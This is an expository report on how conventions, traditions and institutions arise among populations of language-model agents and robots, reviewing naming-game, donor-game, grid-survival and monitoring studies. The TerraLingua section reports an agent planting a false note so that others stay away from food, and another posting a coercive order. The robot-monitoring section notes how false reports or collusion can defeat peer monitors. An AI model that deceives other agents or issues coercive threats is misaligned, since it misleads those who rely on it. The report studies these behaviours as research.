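Agents can reach a convention with even less than a list of words. In the 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a rule called "highest cumulative reward", in which an agent looks only at its own recent payoffs and switches actions when the other action has earned more over that period. They proved that in coordination games like the one above, a population following this rule will almost certainly reach a convention if it runs long enough, although no agent observes the population.

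Luc Steels, who worked on robots and language, published a computer experiment in 1995 in which agents developed names and spatial descriptions for one another. Agents that arrived later acquired the existing words. His Talking Heads experiment, begun in 1999, used pairs of robotic cameras facing a board of coloured shapes. One agent named a shape, and the other had to work out which it was. The agents came to share words for distinctions that no programmer had listed.

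Shoham, Tennenholtz and Steels all wrote the learning rule themselves. Nobody trained a language model specifically to play the naming game.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the learning rule with a language model. They used three 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. The standard population had 24 agents, which chose from ten letters of the alphabet.

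At each step the program paired two agents at random. Each received a prompt describing a two-player game, with a reward of 100 points for choosing the same letter and a penalty of 50 for choosing different ones. The prompt listed the agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points, and included an instruction to maximise the agent's own total. It didn't mention a population. The order of the letters changed every time so that agents couldn't agree simply by choosing the first one listed.

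With three of the four models, populations had agreed on a single letter by round 15. A round has as many meetings as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 times. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds.

The agents came close to following a simple rule. After its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if the two letters had matched and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if they had not.

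More surprisingly, the groups favoured some letters over others. In one set of runs the agents could choose only Q or M. Llama 3 agents with no history picked M slightly less than half the time, 2,435 times in 5,000, yet M won all 40 runs. M also won all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude. The Claude result is weak evidence, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

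In Llama 3.1, Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the third meeting, so asking the model once to pick a letter would not reveal it. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had almost no preference between the two words. In most cases, a large enough population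 settled on the same word every time. The size required ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

### How few can overturn a convention

A convention that everybody follows may still be fragile. Experimenters measure this by adding a committed minority, a group of agents that always use a different name.

Such a group does not need a majority, even though the payoff table favours a switch only when q is above one half, because agents judge q from a few recent meetings. Suppose, for example, that each agent in a large population plays whichever name it saw most often in its last five meetings. All of them use Q until a fifth start using M in every meeting. Any other agent then has about a 6 per cent chance that at least three of its last five partners were from that fifth. The agents for which this happens switch, which raises the share using M to nearly 25 per cent. More agents now meet M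 at least three times in five, and the share keeps rising until all of them use M. If only 15 per cent always use M, the share levels off just below 20 per cent. The tipping point under this rule is a committed group of about 16.5 per cent of the population.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found much more variation in language models.

| Model | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
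|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a population that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because those agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the experimenters did only three runs.

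The threshold is between 10 and 40 per cent in theoretical models, and Damon Centola and colleagues found one of 25 per cent in a 2018 experiment on people. Claude's 21 per cent is close to that experimental result, but Llama 2's 67 per cent is a majority. The human figure also varies. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites accounts of real cases ranging from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and political changes to 30–40 per cent for women in leadership.

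Their own results suggest a model has no single threshold. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that could meet only their network neighbours. When a few agents had many more neighbours than the rest, the median threshold was 3 per cent if the committed agents held those well-connected positions and 35 per cent if they held the least connected ones.

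### Are they only alike?

An obvious objection is that 24 copies of one model will agree whether or not they interact. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations always settled on A. Agents with no history already picked A overwhelmingly, so copies of the model would have agreed nearly as well without interacting.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a related criticism in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They gave 14 models the game's rules and asked each model ten times whether the rules resembled any theory. Most models identified a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted how the whole game would end. The agents might therefore be reproducing published research from their training text. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation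 code contains the naming game's deletion rule, which mechanically makes agreement more likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that the deletion rule is a standard part of the game, and that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name will win. A model following a memorised script would also ignore a committed minority, yet minorities succeeded. When asked whether the prompt described one partner or a population, the models always answered one partner. An agent that kept using its first successful name, as the models recommend for two players, would obstruct agreement across the group.

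This is a good answer on which letter wins, but the agents may still have learned from their training text to repeat a success and switch after a failure. People bring such habits to an experiment too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research showing that economics students reach the equilibrium in coordination games more often than others. The answer about the single partner also weakens the larger claim, because an agent that represents only one partner has no expectation about a community and so cannot have the common knowledge Lewis describes.

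To separate the effect of the agents' similarity from that of their interaction, an experimenter can keep the models and the game the same but remove all information about what partners chose. If the agents still agree, interaction was unnecessary. Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran this control in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, with groups of ten agents, ten made-up labels and 200 rounds. They tested five small and medium-sized models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

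None of the 45 runs ended in agreement when agents had no history of their partners' labels. In the last round of these runs, two agents picked at random matched between 21 and 26 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Independent random choices among ten labels would match 10 per cent of the time, so the agents' likeness accounts for some agreement, but far less than a convention requires. With a history of three or ten meetings, all five models reached full agreement at some point in every run. When Saab and Abdallah deleted only the partners' labels from the history text, full agreement disappeared again. Agents in their design change only through their prompts, histories and random sampling, which also weakens the objection about a built-in deletion rule.

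They then mixed models. Under random pairing, a group combining three sizes of Qwen with TinyLlama, a much smaller model, agreed on a label in all three runs. But a group of Qwen, TinyLlama and Yi agents without the middle-sized Qwen repeatedly got stuck with eight agents using one label and two using another. Yi agents adopted a label from a different model in no more than 3 per cent of the cases where they could have, although groups of only Yi agents had no trouble agreeing. Agents can therefore agree without running on the same model, but frequent contact between different models doesn't guarantee agreement.

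For their study of group size, Flint and colleagues had recorded how each of their four models responds to every possible history. Passaro and colleagues used those records to simulate up to 100,000 agents on different networks. In nearly all cases, the agents settled on the same word on every network. But GPT-4o populations choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, and mostly on "he" when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. With 100,000 agents, every run followed this pattern. The agents in both simulations were identical, so the difference must come from who met whom.

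I put less weight on this evidence because both groups used models from early 2025 or before, and Saab and Abdallah's populations were small.

### Who meets whom

In all of these experiments, a program paired the agents. Agents outside the laboratory may choose their own partners, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied whom they would pick. Homophily is the tendency to link with others like oneself. Each simulated network grew from four members to 1,500. Every newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members, with each member's number of connections and one trait, such as age or political orientation. It then chose two, three or five of them to link with. Versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama and Claude made more than a million of these decisions.

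The newcomers favoured both well-connected members and members like themselves. Politics and religion split the networks most, while age and gender had milder effects. The objection about training text is much stronger here than in the naming game, because the prompt gave the agent a human trait and told it that it was joining a social network. A model could therefore reproduce human habits without dealing with another agent.

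Such habits could still affect conventions. When Saab and Abdallah paired agents with the most similar preferences among the labels, a mixed group of four models never reached full agreement in 27 runs, even though every agent played in every round. Subgroups that had settled on different labels seldom met. However, these agents were matched by label preference rather than politics, and neither experiment let agents choose partners while settling on a convention.

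### Applying the four tests

A convention among language models passes the first test, that the pattern cannot be reduced to one machine. The control without partner history shows that agreement depends on the exchange, and the reversal between "she" and "he" shows that which word wins can also depend on it. Bülbül calls this kind of regularity an artificial social fact. But in a large population the same word usually wins every time, so anyone with a full record of one model's responses and the rule for pairing agents could calculate the winner in advance. The company that trained the model has then had a large part in choosing the convention, possibly without knowing it.

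The evidence suggests that newcomers adopt existing conventions, though some of it is indirect. Agents that joined Steels's populations late learned the existing vocabulary. Flint Ashery and colleagues added no newcomers, but their figures for Llama 3.1 can be used to estimate how one would behave. A newcomer to a population that had settled on the convention M would pick M about half the time in its first meeting. In its second meeting, it would pick M 99 per cent of the time if the first had been a match and 95 per cent if it had been a mismatch, so about 97 per cent of newcomers would pick M in their second meeting.

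Conventions fail the test of consequences because the agents cannot refuse a partner or penalise a breach. An agent that uses the wrong letter loses 50 points, but so does its partner, which did nothing wrong, and the experimenter's program imposes both losses. These losses are more like the blown fuse than the battery withholding its power. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the agents have a shared strategy, without a "must" or an "or else".

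These experiments didn't test whether a convention outlasts its members, because the same agents played from start to finish. Even with the same members, agreement sometimes broke down. In Saab and Abdallah's experiments, groups of agents using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached full agreement in all 72 runs and later lost it in every one, though some recovered it by the end. Groups using the 32-billion-parameter version lost it in only three runs.

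If an experimenter replaced the members of a Llama 3.1 population one at a time, M would probably survive, because newcomers conform quickly. Replacing all 24 at once would erase the only record of the convention, the agents' lists of recent meetings. The new population would very likely settle on M anyway, as Llama 3.1 did in all 40 runs, so an observer who saw only the letters could mistake this for a tradition.

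## How practices pass from one machine to another

A practice is a tradition only if later members of a population follow it because earlier members did. Researchers call this kind of inheritance cultural evolution and divide it into three processes. Variation means members act in different ways. Transmission means one member adopts a way of acting from another, for instance by watching it or reading what it wrote. Selection means some ways of acting spread more than others, often because they work better.

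Suppose one charger on a street starts charging at midnight and another waits until two, when the tariff drops (variation). A newly installed charger reads the second one's log and also waits until two (transmission). The charger that starts at midnight runs up higher bills, so other chargers don't copy its settings (selection).

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, find that machines take part in all three processes of variation, transmission and selection. Game-playing programs add variation when they discover strategies that no person had tried. Chatbots transmit what they learned from human text to the people who use them. Recommendation algorithms select which songs and posts reach people, and people also select among machines, for example by rating a model's answers during its training. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the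 same three processes and also includes human preferences among the forces that shape machine behaviour.

Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as culture "mediated or generated by machines". Their definition covers a song that a streaming service recommends to one listener because another liked it. Most of their examples have a person sending or receiving, but this report uses the term more narrowly, for practices that machines produce, pass on and select.

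### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, who was working in London on the theory of natural selection, derived an equation that separates two reasons why a population's average behaviour can change from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z measures some behaviour of each agent, and z̄ is the population average. The number of copies an agent leaves is w, with average w̄, and Δz is the difference between a copy's behaviour and that of the agent it came from. The first term, the covariance, represents selection and is positive if agents with a high z leave more copies than the rest. The second term is the average change during copying, where E is the average over all agents.

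Suppose four home batteries each lend neighbours a share of their spare power. Batteries that lend more save more money, because neighbours lend to batteries that lend. Every month the households replace the batteries' software with copies from the ones that saved most, and each copy lends a slightly smaller share than the original.

| Battery | Share it lends | Copies it leaves | Share each copy lends |
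|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | |
| B | 40% | 1 | 35% |
| C | 60% | 1 | 55% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 75% |

The average share is 50 per cent and the average number of copies is 1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, which is 65 − 50 = 15. The copying term is (0 − 5 − 5 − 10)/4 = −5. The average therefore rises by 15 − 5 = 10 points, which matches the 60 per cent that the four new batteries lend on average. Cooperation spreads even though each copy is less cooperative than its model.

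Suppose instead that each battery leaves exactly one copy, however well it did, and that a language model rewrites the instructions each time to make them ten points more generous. The average again rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but the covariance is zero and success played no part in the change. A chart of the average would look the same in both cases, which is a serious problem when interpreting the experiments.

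### What gets copied

Machines can pass on practices through shared memory and files. One agent leaves a note on a server and another reads it later, perhaps after the first is gone. Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can work the same way. The text stays exactly as written, but agents that read it do not have to act on it.

A prompt, the written instructions for how an agent should behave, can also pass from an agent that did well to a new one, with or without changes.

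Software updates copy practices most faithfully. A manufacturer can install the same new program on a million chargers overnight, which also removes the variation among them. If the manufacturer's engineers wrote the program, it is a factory setting. An update would pass on practices the machines developed only if it drew on what the chargers had done, for instance if the company fitted the new version to the logs of the most successful ones.

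Finally, developers can train one model on another's output, so that a practice enters the model itself. DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a model from the Qwen family on text that its larger model R1 had written. Training models this way tends to reduce variety. Brinkmann and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine-made data favours whatever is already common until only a few traits remain. They think human contributions may prove crucial in preventing it, but that machines could probably find ways to preserve variety by themselves.

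### Ten generations of a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether generosity could spread through prompts. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the specific scores are mostly of historical interest.

Each population had 12 agents running on one model, and each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired the agents, and one agent in each pair could give up any amount of its resource for the other to receive twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never repay its donor. But a donor could see what the recipient had given the last time it was the donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

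The extra steps in the record matter because an agent that gave nothing may be a miser or may have refused to help one. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one step, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and didn't emerge among Gemini agents.

Before playing, each agent wrote its strategy in a sentence. After the last round, the six richest agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to write their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

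Average wealth rose reliably only with Claude, and only in three of its five runs. It fell slightly in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini runs improved before cooperation collapsed. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population starting below some threshold of generosity is bound to end up uncooperative, though five runs are very little evidence for such a threshold.

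The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with a gift of 62 per cent and based later gifts on a weighted average of three earlier donations, giving less to partners that had given little. The opening gift in a sample GPT-4o strategy fell from 20 per cent in the first generation to 6 per cent in the tenth.

In a second version, a donor could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude populations became richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, a few times in all. The threat of punishment alone may have produced this gain, but the runs varied so much that chance could also explain much of it.

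Generosity probably spread among the Claude agents partly because generous agents did better. In the best Claude run, the survivors were the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The second term of the Price equation measures this kind of bias in transmission, separately from selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they couldn't rule out such a bias.

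### A control for copying bias

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control in a different experiment. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to solve the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the problem. Every answer earned an agent 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token of output (a word or part of one) cost one unit.

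When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral version had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and copied prompts from randomly chosen agents, which left copying bias but no selection. The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, so they could not plan for either.

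| Version | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The rise in the neutral version is large, though not statistically significant over ten runs. Without that row, a reader would credit selection with the whole 57-point rise in the first market, when perhaps half of it came about because the rewriting model tends to make prompts more thorough. But one can't simply subtract one row from the other, because the first market replaced fewer agents per round (0.74 on average, against 2) and its prompts therefore went through fewer rewrites.

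The token market is a clearer case because selection there worked against such drift. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. No rule penalised accuracy, but it collapsed because agents that wrote less also got fewer answers right.

This is good evidence that selection can change what machines inherit without any agent intending it. It doesn't show how much of the earlier cooperation among Claude agents came from selection, because Pilgrim and colleagues did not rerun the donor game.

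### Notes left on a grid

In both of these experiments, a program outside the population did the copying, on a schedule the researchers had set. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulation in which the agents decide for themselves what to write down and what to take from others.

Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, each running on the DeepSeek model mentioned above. Each agent begins with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains more by moving onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It sees only nearby squares and has a short private memory. It can give energy to a neighbour or take energy from one, and it can spend energy to create an offspring, which inherits its personality scores with small random changes.

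An agent can also leave a text note, which the researchers call an artifact. The note stays on its square for as long as its author specified, possibly forever, and any agent that comes there can read, rewrite, take or destroy it. One agent left path markers that others later used to find food. In another case, a series of notes began with records of first meetings and offers to collaborate, grew into a list of projects, and ended as a protocol for sharing energy that drew on separate notes about where food was. Agents could also mislead each other with notes. One wrote that food was sparse in the south because, according to its recorded reasoning, it wanted the others to keep away.

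The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each and for at most 3,000 steps. Six of them show the pattern best.

| Version | What was different | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce food, readable notes, a mild prompt to explore | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Inert | Agents could write notes but not read any | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No Motivation | The prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
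| Long Memory | Agents saw their last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and 20 steps of history | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | The prompt urged agents to innovate | 108 | 9.6 |

To measure culture, the researchers had two Claude models read the logs after each run, a procedure they call the AI Anthropologist. It scored each new note from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier notes in the run. It also drew a family tree, in which an older note counts as a parent if the writer of the new one reused it, changed it or referred to its ideas. Separately, formulas rated the text's complexity based on its vocabulary and sentence structure, how well it compressed, and how hard it was for a language model to predict.

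Most notes scored zero for novelty. In Core only about 0.4 per cent scored above 3, but the longest line of descent among notes in each run averaged 175 steps. The researchers conclude that culture accumulates when a population lasts long enough, its notes stay readable, its agents don't have too much history to process, and the prompt encourages invention without crowding out the search for food.

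The Inert version supports the point about readable notes. Its populations outlived those in Core by nearly 600 steps on average, yet their family trees stayed shallow. That is partly true by construction, since nobody can build on a note that nobody can read, but it does confirm that practices passed through the notes. If the notes held useful knowledge, though, the Core populations, which could read them, should have survived longer. The researchers suggest that agents without notes to read had less to process. If so, the accumulated culture was a net burden, at least for survival.

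Other comparisons are weaker. The researchers describe lineages in Abundance as relatively shallow, with an average maximum depth of 102. But those populations lasted only a quarter as long as those in Core, so their lineages deepened about twice as fast and may have been shallower only because the agents died out. The complexity score is also doubtful, because it was highest in Creative, where populations lasted barely longer than one agent's lifespan and had little time to inherit anything.

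The notes outlasted their writers, something the naming-game experiments never tested. A Core population lasted about 17 full lifespans. It is harder to say whether the *practices* lasted. Late in one run, an agent posted an order that all beings report to a certain square and warned that "Non-compliance will be met with decisive action". In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, this has a "must" and something like an "or else". But a note could not change anything on the grid by itself, so another agent would have had to carry out the threat, and the survival of the text doesn't show that anybody obeyed it.

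### The other "machine culture"

Some researchers use the phrase for something that involves no inheritance. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave American and Chinese models eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology, in English and Chinese, with 100 independent trials for each combination. GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did most of the tasks, and separate image generators did the drawing. One task asks which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. In studies of people, East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans more often pair it with the dog.

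Neither the developer's country nor the prompt's language reliably predicted whether a model would answer like people from the corresponding culture. The American models often showed the attention to context that psychologists associate with East Asia. In tasks about emotion, the models answered in a uniformly cheerful tone, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training on human feedback. They conclude that the models have a machine culture, a set of statistical regularities unlike any human culture.

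The findings may well be sound, but no model tested received another's answers, so GPT-4o would have responded the same way if it had been the only model. If regularities of this kind count as culture, then a thousand isolated copies of one model share a culture simply because they are copies.

Another reason to keep the two uses apart is that a regularity inside one model is often the rival explanation for what looks like a tradition. Such a regularity enters the Price equation through the copying term, because a model that rewrites a prompt tends to make it more like what the model would have written anyway. The cheerful manner that Hu and colleagues describe could make a population of agents more generous every generation, even if generous agents never did better than the others.

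### Old culture or new?

Even where one machine clearly learns from another, the agents may only be passing human culture among themselves, because language models learned from human text. The TerraLingua agents wrote wikis, manifestos and protocols, all forms that people invented. The donor game has the same problem, and Vallinder and Hughes note that such games may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's.

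Brinkmann and colleagues also contrast language models, which mainly learn to reproduce human culture, with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and found better strategies than people had. These strategies were new, but the program learned by itself, so no practice passed through a population of machines. The practices did pass to people. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they improved sharply after 2016, when the earlier AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Populations of language models pass on plenty of practices, but little of what they pass on is clearly new.

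The objection doesn't apply equally to everything the agents wrote. An agent can't learn from its training text where the food is on a randomly generated grid. If it follows a note to that food, it has learned something from another machine, even though the idea of leaving a note is ancient. So machines can already have local knowledge of their own. It is still unclear whether they can have practices of their own, such as a way of dividing work or keeping promises that didn't come from people.

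If two machine populations share a practice, that is only weak evidence that one learned it from the other. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites experiments in which people with no connection to one another invented surprisingly similar systems of categories. Copies of a single model have far more in common than those people did, so two populations of them could also develop the same practice independently.

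Moving a practice from one group of machines to another would give better evidence. For example, if the batteries on one street start to mark loans of power in a shared log and refuse to lend to any battery with too many marks, an experimenter could first run many isolated batteries with the same model and prices to see how often they come up with the scheme unaided. If they rarely do, the experimenter could give the log to new batteries on a second street, and a version with the marks scrambled to new batteries on a third. If the scheme takes hold only on the second street, the log transmitted it. A fourth street where batteries copy at random, as in the neutral market, would show whether the scheme spreads because it works or because the model is biased toward it.

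To rule out a human source, the experimenter would also need a problem that people have not already written about, such as a grid with newly invented rules. The experimenter could then ask a single agent for the best strategy. If it immediately proposes the scheme the population uses, the population added nothing. A scheme that no single agent finds in its lifetime, and that later generations reach only by improving on earlier notes, would be much stronger evidence that the population developed it.

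To spread, a practice should also benefit the machines. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, reports that people can learn and preserve strategies that machines discovered if, among other conditions, the strategies are easy enough to pass on and visibly better than the alternatives. If machines choose what to copy by results, their practices would need the same visible advantage. In TerraLingua, however, the populations that could not read one another's notes lasted longest.

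## Institutions that people build for machines

Agents in the donor game could punish one another, and a TerraLingua agent threatened to, but neither population had rules about who could punish whom and for what. Computer scientists have been writing such rules for machines since the late 1990s. Their systems show that machines can operate under an institution they did not help make.

### An auction that blocks bad bids

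*On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2001) sets out how to specify an institution for software agents. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that runs such an institution. The program is meant to handle agents that different people wrote in different programming languages, including agents that may be fraudulent.

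The designer of an electronic institution first lists the roles, such as buyer, seller and trade manager. Each activity is a scene, with a script that fixes which role can send which message at each point. A map of the scenes shows where each role can go next. The designer also lists the duties that an action creates. For example, accepting an offer in one scene obliges the buyer to pay in another. A graphical editor called ISLANDER saves these rules in a file, which AMELI reads and enforces.

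Suppose a company's agent wants to buy copper wire in an auction where buyers and sellers both name prices. It asks to enter, and AMELI assigns it a "governor", a small program through which all its messages must pass. In the meeting room, the agent registers its interest. When enough traders want the same commodity, the trade manager opens a trading room, and the agent moves there as a buyer. The auction starts once the minimum number of buyers and sellers have arrived.

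The agent then sends a bid to its governor, which passes it to the program in charge of the scene. This program checks that a buyer can bid at this point and that the bid meets the designer's constraints. If so, the bid goes to the other traders and the auction moves on. If not, nobody else receives it, and the governor sends the agent the reason. In the run that Esteva and colleagues show, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros and got this reply.

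BIGWire lost nothing by its bad bid because AMELI blocked the message. A rule like this needs no penalty, since nobody can break it. A buyer can, however, accept an offer and then not pay. The governor adds the debt to a list when the buyer accepts and deletes it when the buyer pays, but the 2004 description includes no penalty for a buyer that never pays. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutional AI* that AMELI also applies sanctions, and a designer could add some.

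An electronic institution easily passes two of the four tests. Newcomers have to follow the script, and the auction would run the same way if every trader were replaced at once, because the rules are in the file. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) explicitly separates an institution from its members by defining it as four sets (artifacts, roles, actions and norms) that don't refer to any particular robot. A norm might require exactly one goalkeeper per team, whichever robot plays in goal, so the same institution can govern physically different machines. Such an institution's survival is less impressive than a tradition's, though, because any file lasts until somebody deletes it.

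### Robots that watch one another

AMELI can block a message, but a car on the road has no governor to block its movements. Bicchi, Fagiolini and Pallottino (2010), in *Towards a Society of Robots*, look for rules that would let robots from many manufacturers, with separate and possibly conflicting goals, share a space. In their highway example, each car goes fast until it finds a slower car ahead. It then moves left if the left lane is free and slows down if it isn't. It returns to the right as soon as there is room. Each car has to check only a few neighbours, so the same rules work for five cars or five hundred, and cars can join or leave at any time.

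Suppose car 1 stays in the second lane although the lane to its right is free. Another car can't immediately conclude that car 1 is breaking the rules, because something may be beside it, out of view. The detection works as follows:

1. The watching car measures how car 1 moves and notes which vehicles it can see around it.
2. It runs a copy of the traffic rules to predict what car 1 could properly do, allowing for every arrangement of vehicles in the areas it can't see.
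3. It compares these predictions with what car 1 did.
4. If none fits, car 1 is uncooperative. If exactly one fits and doesn't depend on the hidden areas, car 1 is cooperative. Otherwise the watcher stays uncertain.
5. The watchers exchange maps of where a hidden vehicle could be, and each keeps only the places that appear on every map it has.

In the simulation, cars 2 to 5 watch car 1, and their radio links form the chain 5–2–3–4. In this simplified version, the strip of road beside car 1 is divided into four cells, and each watcher can see that one cell is empty. The table lists the cells where each watcher cannot rule out a hidden vehicle.

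| | Car 5 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| After round 1 | 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| After round 2 | 4 | none | none | 1 |
| After round 3 | none | none | none | none |

With no cell left, nothing can excuse car 1. In the simulation, which had the same pattern, cars 2 and 3 reached the verdict after two rounds and the other two after three. Bicchi and colleagues prove that, in a connected network, every watcher ends up with the map that a central observer would have made from their combined views. This takes at most as many rounds as there are links between the two watchers furthest apart.

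The proof assumes that the cars exchange correct information and that none covers for another. Otherwise the method is fragile, because it rules out a cell as soon as one car reports it empty. If a vehicle is in cell 4 and only car 4 can see it, one false report from car 4 is enough for the method to convict an innocent car. The Cagliari trust scores at least gave less weight to cars known to send false reports.

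The same monitors can distinguish a car that breaks the rules from one that follows different rules. In another example, some cars follow right-hand traffic rules, some follow left-hand rules, and emergency vehicles can use both. When an emergency vehicle overtakes on the left, the monitors rule out the left-hand rules. When it later overtakes on the right, they also rule out the right-hand rules, and one of them identifies it as an emergency vehicle.

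Every car is programmed to keep right, but the verdict on car 1 is not built in, since no car could have reached it alone. Bicchi and colleagues discuss isolating and neutralising intruders but work out only how to detect them, so car 1 faces no consequence.

### Ostrom's principles as a program

Ostrom found that some communities managed a shared resource for a long time without a private owner or central control, and she identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) turned the first six into logical rules that a computer can apply.

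| Ostrom's principle | What it becomes for machines |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A gatekeeper admits and expels members, and only members can make valid demands |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | The way of dividing the resource changes with the amount available |
| 3. Those affected help choose the rules | Members vote on how to divide it |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | One member, the monitor, reports others that take too much |
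| 5. Graduated sanctions | Offenders lose the right to demand for 5, then 10, then 15 rounds, and then their membership |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | An offender can appeal to the head, the member that allocates the resource and imposes sanctions |
| 7. No challenge from outside authorities | Nothing, because the simulation has no outside authority |
| 8. Institutions within institutions | Left for later work |

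The rules distinguish what an agent can physically do from what it has the *power* to do, meaning what counts within the institution. A demand counts only if the agent is a member, hasn't already made a demand that round and isn't under sanction. But an agent can always physically take too much, which is why this institution needs penalties and AMELI's auction mostly doesn't.

Before agents can share a resource, they may have to provide it. Pitt and colleagues describe this stage with a standard game in which agent i's payoff is

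uᵢ = (α/n)(r₁ + … + rₙ) + β(1 − rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of its resource that agent i provides, and n is the number of agents. The weights α, for the common pool, and β, for what an agent keeps, satisfy α > β and α/n < β. Suppose four houses share a battery and each has 3 kilowatt-hours of surplus solar power at noon. Each surplus is worth 3 units if the house uses it at once (β = 3) and 6 in the evening (α = 6). If all four houses provide everything, each gets 6. If house D keeps its surplus, D gets 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5 and the others get 4.5 each. Each house does better by keeping its surplus, whatever the others do, but if they all keep it, each gets only 3.

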